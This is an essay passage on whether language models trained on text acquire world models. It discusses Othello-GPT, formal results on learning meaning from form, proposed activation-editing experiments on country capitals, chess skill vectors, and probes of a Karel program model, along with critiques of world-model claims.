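People select what to write, get things wrong and make things up. A model that predicts their text has to predict the mistakes and inventions too, so training rewards it for tracking writers as well as facts. This adds possible interpretations of the model's states that don't arise with Othello. A state that seems to be about Poland's capital might represent the capital, what the present writer believes it to be, or the city people usually name. Experimenters can use cases where these differ to test which one the state represents.

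Finally, text doesn't cover the world evenly. In this respect it is more like games between people than random games, so the championship version of Othello-GPT, which became unreliable outside familiar lines of play, is probably a better guide to language models than the version trained on random games. If so, we should expect a language model's states to match the world on subjects that are often written about and to fail to match it on neglected ones. But text also contains many direct descriptions, so a language model doesn't have to work out everything from sparse clues the way Othello-GPT did.

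### What an ideal learner could get from text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, ask what a perfect learner with unlimited text could work out about the meanings of expressions. They answer for artificial languages. The learner gets its information from assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value. Programmers write assertions such as "assert x == 3" to test their code, and usually expect them to hold. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is a similar statement in English.

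Merrill and his co-authors write ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ for the value of an expression *e* in a context *κ*, which is the text before and after it. The symbol ∅ means that the expression isn't valid there, and *λ*² is the empty context. A language is strongly transparent if, for every expression and every context,

⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e* | *λ*²⟧ ≠ ∅, or ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ∅

An expression has the same value wherever it is valid. In plain arithmetic, 2+6 is always 8. This fails with variables, because x+6 is 8 after x = 2 but 9 after x = 3.

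The learner may make any finite number of queries of the form "Do *e* and *e*′ have the same value in context *κ*?" and has to turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't make queries, then receives two representations and a context. If the second program can always determine whether the two expressions have the same value in that context, the learner has *emulated* the language.

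A learner can always emulate a strongly transparent language with a simple procedure. It tests all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first that has the same value as the target expression. That string's position in the order is the expression's representation. For 2+6 and 4+4 the search stops at 8, so both get the same number. Strong transparency guarantees that expressions that are equal on their own are equal in every context where they are valid.

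Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages in which a function called leq() returns True if a number *n* is smaller than a hidden number *m*. Each language has its own *m*, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner checks values of *n* up to 100 and leq() always returns True. The hidden number could then be infinite or 101. The learner builds the same representations in both languages because it receives the same answers, yet the languages differ from *n* = 101 onwards. However many values the learner checks before stopping, some finite *m* would give the same answers as an infinite one.

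That impossibility depends on requiring the learner to be right for every *n*, however large, and never make an error. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper bound, the learner can find *m* by repeatedly halving the range. They say they prove nothing about natural language, but they expect it to be harder because the value of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. In their framework, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text.

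Othello transcripts don't meet the condition if we treat each move as an expression and the board it produces as its value, because the same move can produce different boards. D6 leaves five discs on the board as an opening move, but seven when played after C5, C6. The condition holds only if we treat whole move histories as the expressions, since a history such as C5, C6 leads to the same board in every game. But transcripts contain no assertions, so a network has to infer from the moves that follow that two histories lead to the same position.

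Neither theorem therefore explains what Othello-GPT learned. Its success shows that dependence on context doesn't by itself prevent learning. The impossibility proof also needs an unbounded hidden number, whereas an Othello game has at most 60 moves. Context still makes learning harder in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) removed strong transparency from an artificial logic language, kept everything else the same, and found that language models became substantially worse at emulating its meaning.

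Emulation wouldn't give a model distal content either. It preserves which expressions have the same value, but not what the values are, much as Othello transcripts fit sixteen descriptions of the physical board. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a matter of picking out an object in the world, a system with no access to the world can't grasp meaning in that direct sense.

### Making the world and the text compete

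In Othello, the board state is unusually easy to recover from the input, and for the same reason it is hard to distinguish from the input. With ordinary text, the state of the world is harder to recover but easier to distinguish from the input. Williams describes an experiment that would take advantage of this difference.

He starts from a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the way three language models encode colour words, such as "violet" and "olive", with a standard map of the colours people perceive. They found a modest but statistically significant match. The models might be using information about colours, or they might be using patterns in how people write about colours. Those patterns resemble the relations among the colours themselves, so in the second case the match would be a side effect.

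To decide between such explanations, Williams proposes adjusting the activations at some layer so that they match the world more closely, then adjusting them so that they match the word statistics more closely, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. The comparison works only where the world and the statistics differ. His examples are countries whose best-known city probably appears with the country's name more often than the capital does:

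| Country | Capital | City that probably appears with it most often |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |

France doesn't work for the experiment, because any change that brings the activations closer to the true capital also brings them closer to the statistics. Every position in ordinary Othello has the same problem, because the board and the group of equivalent histories never diverge.

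The experiment also needs a standard of success, and Williams uses an imaginary case to show that there are two. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the change still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to answer correctly, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

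Williams thinks training determines which standard applies. A model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of predicting what people write. Many language models then go through a further stage in which people compare their answers. False answers tend to lose these comparisons because they are false, so he concludes that such models can have tasks that involve getting facts right.

In the Polish case, the choice of standard determines the result before the experiment is run, because changing the model's state from Warsaw to Kraków would make its answers truer and its predictions worse. For a model trained only on prediction, the experiment therefore needs cases in which a better match with the world would improve prediction. Williams suggests that a model might start from the true capital and adjust its output when the text appears to come from somebody who is bad at geography.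 Information about the true capitals would then help it predict text from atlases, quizzes and confused writers.

Critics could make the experiment harder by picking a better statistical rival. "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but most writers presumably put "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". The statistics for that phrase match the facts, so experimenters again couldn't separate the two. They would need facts that most writers get wrong, or a training set with planted falsehoods.

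Existing work covers only parts of this. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that adding a vector to a model's activations changed its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector often moved the output from other countries towards their capitals, such as from "China" towards "Beijing", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the model uses a relation between activations, which is the first of Williams's two conditions for exploiting a correspondence. However, that relation could come from word statistics just as well as from geography.

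Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came closer in *More than Correlation*. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming a city's country. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. But Williams notes that the experimenters didn't make the rival change of pushing the activations towards or away from the word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text.

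Human feedback may give language models a link to the world that Othello-GPT lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models trained on text alone can have states about the world, especially after training on human feedback, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. However, raters can reward only what they believe. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a rater who had missed the news would mark "Warsaw" as correct and "Kraków" as a mistake. Feedback therefore links a model to the world only where the raters are right, as they usually are about familiar facts.

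### Player skill and program states

Two experiments are intermediate cases between Othello and ordinary text. In the first, the input does not determine the hidden fact, as is often true of text. In the second, the input describes parts of a small world, and the model must infer the rest.

Karvonen tested whether his chess networks, whose internal boards he had already probed, also encoded how strong the players were. The transcripts contained only moves, so he took his labels from Lichess, which records players' Elo ratings, numbers that rise and fall with their results. His probes used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. They were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with about 70% on untrained networks. The results for estimating the exact rating were less impressive. The average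 error was 150 points, against 215 for an untrained network, but most games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so even poor guesses were usually close.

He then edited the networks with a "skill vector". One way to get such a vector is to average the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtract the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added or subtracted the vector while the networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting. In half of the comparisons, each game began with 20 random moves. The figures are the percentages of games that the networks won:

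| Network and start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen checked that the edited networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so the losses don't just reflect illegal moves. He suggests that after 20 random moves a network predicts the sort of moves weak players make, and that adding skill corrects this.

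A player's skill, unlike the current board, helps cause the moves in the network's input and isn't determined by them, since a strong player can have a terrible game. The network's state might instead represent something proximal, namely how good the moves in the transcript have been. But skill and the quality of past moves can diverge, unlike the board and the group of histories.

With the random openings, for example, the network's state indicates weak players if Karvonen's explanation is correct, although no weak player made those moves. The state is accurate if it is about the moves, which were bad, but mistaken if it is about the players, because the input was misleading. His results fit both readings, since each predicts poor play after a poor opening. A version of Williams's experiment might distinguish them. Researchers could train one probe on players' ratings and another on the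 quality of the moves so far, choose games in which strong players started badly, and test which probe's edit improves the network's predictions more.

The second experiment comes from *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023). It used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Each training text contained five pairs of 8×8 grids, written as rows of tokens, followed by a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. The texts never showed the robot's position partway through a program.

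Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these texts, which contained random programs of six to ten commands. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. While it was writing, they ran the unfinished program and trained probes to read three facts from the model's activations: which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether an obstacle lay ahead. Averaged over the three, linear probes reached 63.2% and the most powerful ones 82.3%. In the second half of training, the scores rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

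The most powerful probe needed two hidden layers, so it might have worked out the robot's position from a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean, so that "turn left" might mean "move forward". A probe that interpreted a record of the commands should learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones. But probes trained on alternative meanings were less accurate, which suggests that the model had done some of the interpretation itself.

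They also tried to decode where the robot would be after commands that the model hadn't written yet. Two commands ahead, the best probe reached 77.3%, slightly more than the 75.6% from taking the robot's current state and assuming it won't change. One command ahead, the same assumption did better than the probe, 83.9% to 79.2%. This is weak evidence that the model plans the robot's route.

These texts resemble ordinary writing more than Othello transcripts do. They describe a situation before and after some events and leave out the middle, as a story might mention that someone left home and arrived at work. But the starting grid and the commands still determine everything the probes tested for, so the earlier problem arises again. (They don't determine how many markers lie under the robot, because its token hides them.) Changing the meanings of the commands provides evidence against the hypothesis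 that the model's state only records the text, but not against the hypothesis that it represents the set of grids and programs that put the robot on a given square.

Researchers could loosen this connection by adding some features of ordinary text. For example, if some training texts gave the wrong starting grid, following the commands from that grid would lead to a different position than following them from the real one.

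### From Othello-GPT to language models

In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls the Othello-GPT work a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, meaning that they "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words". He has "little doubt" that models trained on human text do the same. He concludes that these models understand the world to some extent, though he acknowledges that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

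The Othello results support part of this. They refute the general claim that next-token prediction can only produce a store of surface patterns. If a network can acquire a usable board state from lists of moves, the training method alone is no reason to think that a language model can't acquire states about other things.

Whether language models have acquired distal content is a separate question, and transcripts differ from natural-language text in ways that make it hard to infer the answer from models trained on games. Ng's phrase about what the world is really like also fits the randomly generated games badly, because those games consisted only of the moves and the program that chose them.

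Ng also notes that a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless the model understands the world. This suggests that some of the model's states don't depend on particular words. But it doesn't show that those states are about the world, for the same reason as with the renamed squares in the Iago variant of Othello. English and French sentences may share many patterns of use, and a model could match those patterns without having states about the things the sentences describe.

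Others have taken a similar step from game models to language models. Quanta Magazine describes world models as "a convenient explanation" for abilities that chatbots were not explicitly trained to have, such as playing Othello. The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports on work by Yuan and Søgaard. But their experiment tested what language models learned from Othello moves, so it extends the Othello result to more model designs, not to text.

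In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) raise a different objection to the last step of Ng's argument, which goes from world models to understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that a system could have one and still lack human-level understanding.

One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and the falling dominoes test whether any smaller number divides 641. If one does, a certain row falls. The row stays standing because 641 is prime. This is a better explanation than the one a system that tracked every domino could give, which is that no neighbouring domino ever hit the row.

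They make the same point about proofs and theories. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone who pictures electrons jumping between the orbits of Niels Bohr's atom misses the point of the theory if they don't know that Bohr was trying to explain the sharp lines in the light atoms give off.

One response is that a world model could include a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi reply that if anything may count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the framework. Their complaint is fair about the framework in general, but less so about particular cases, because researchers could test for a particular state and might find nothing. They could probe a network for "641 is prime" and edit any representation they found, as they did for the disc on D5.

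In any case, the objection concerns how much a world model is worth, not what it represents. A state could represent the discs on a board even if the network had no grasp of why a player would want them there.

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants more than Gupta and Pruthi do. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board state has meaningful content and that the network uses it, and asks what other abilities follow. Two systems could have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, and so give the same answer to every question about the map. If both then received reports about a new set of paths, covering all fifteen possible connections between six places, one might draw a new map while the other could only go on using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference.

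On this argument, "build" can mean two things when applied to Othello-GPT. Training built a board state that the trained network can apply to positions it has never encountered, but it doesn't follow that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Wu avoids accusing Ng of claiming this, since Ng describes what happened during training. But readers who hear that language models build world models may well imagine that a model forms a new one whenever it encounters something unfamiliar.

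People can explain the rules of a new game to a language model in words, which they could not do with Othello-GPT. Wu treats learning a game this way as a separate ability from finding the rules in examples. This ability could also help researchers look for distal content. An experimenter could describe a new game to a language model, give it a list of moves and probe for the board, then repeat the test with the same moves but a different rule for what they do. The correct board would change, although the full input, which includes the rules, would still determine it.
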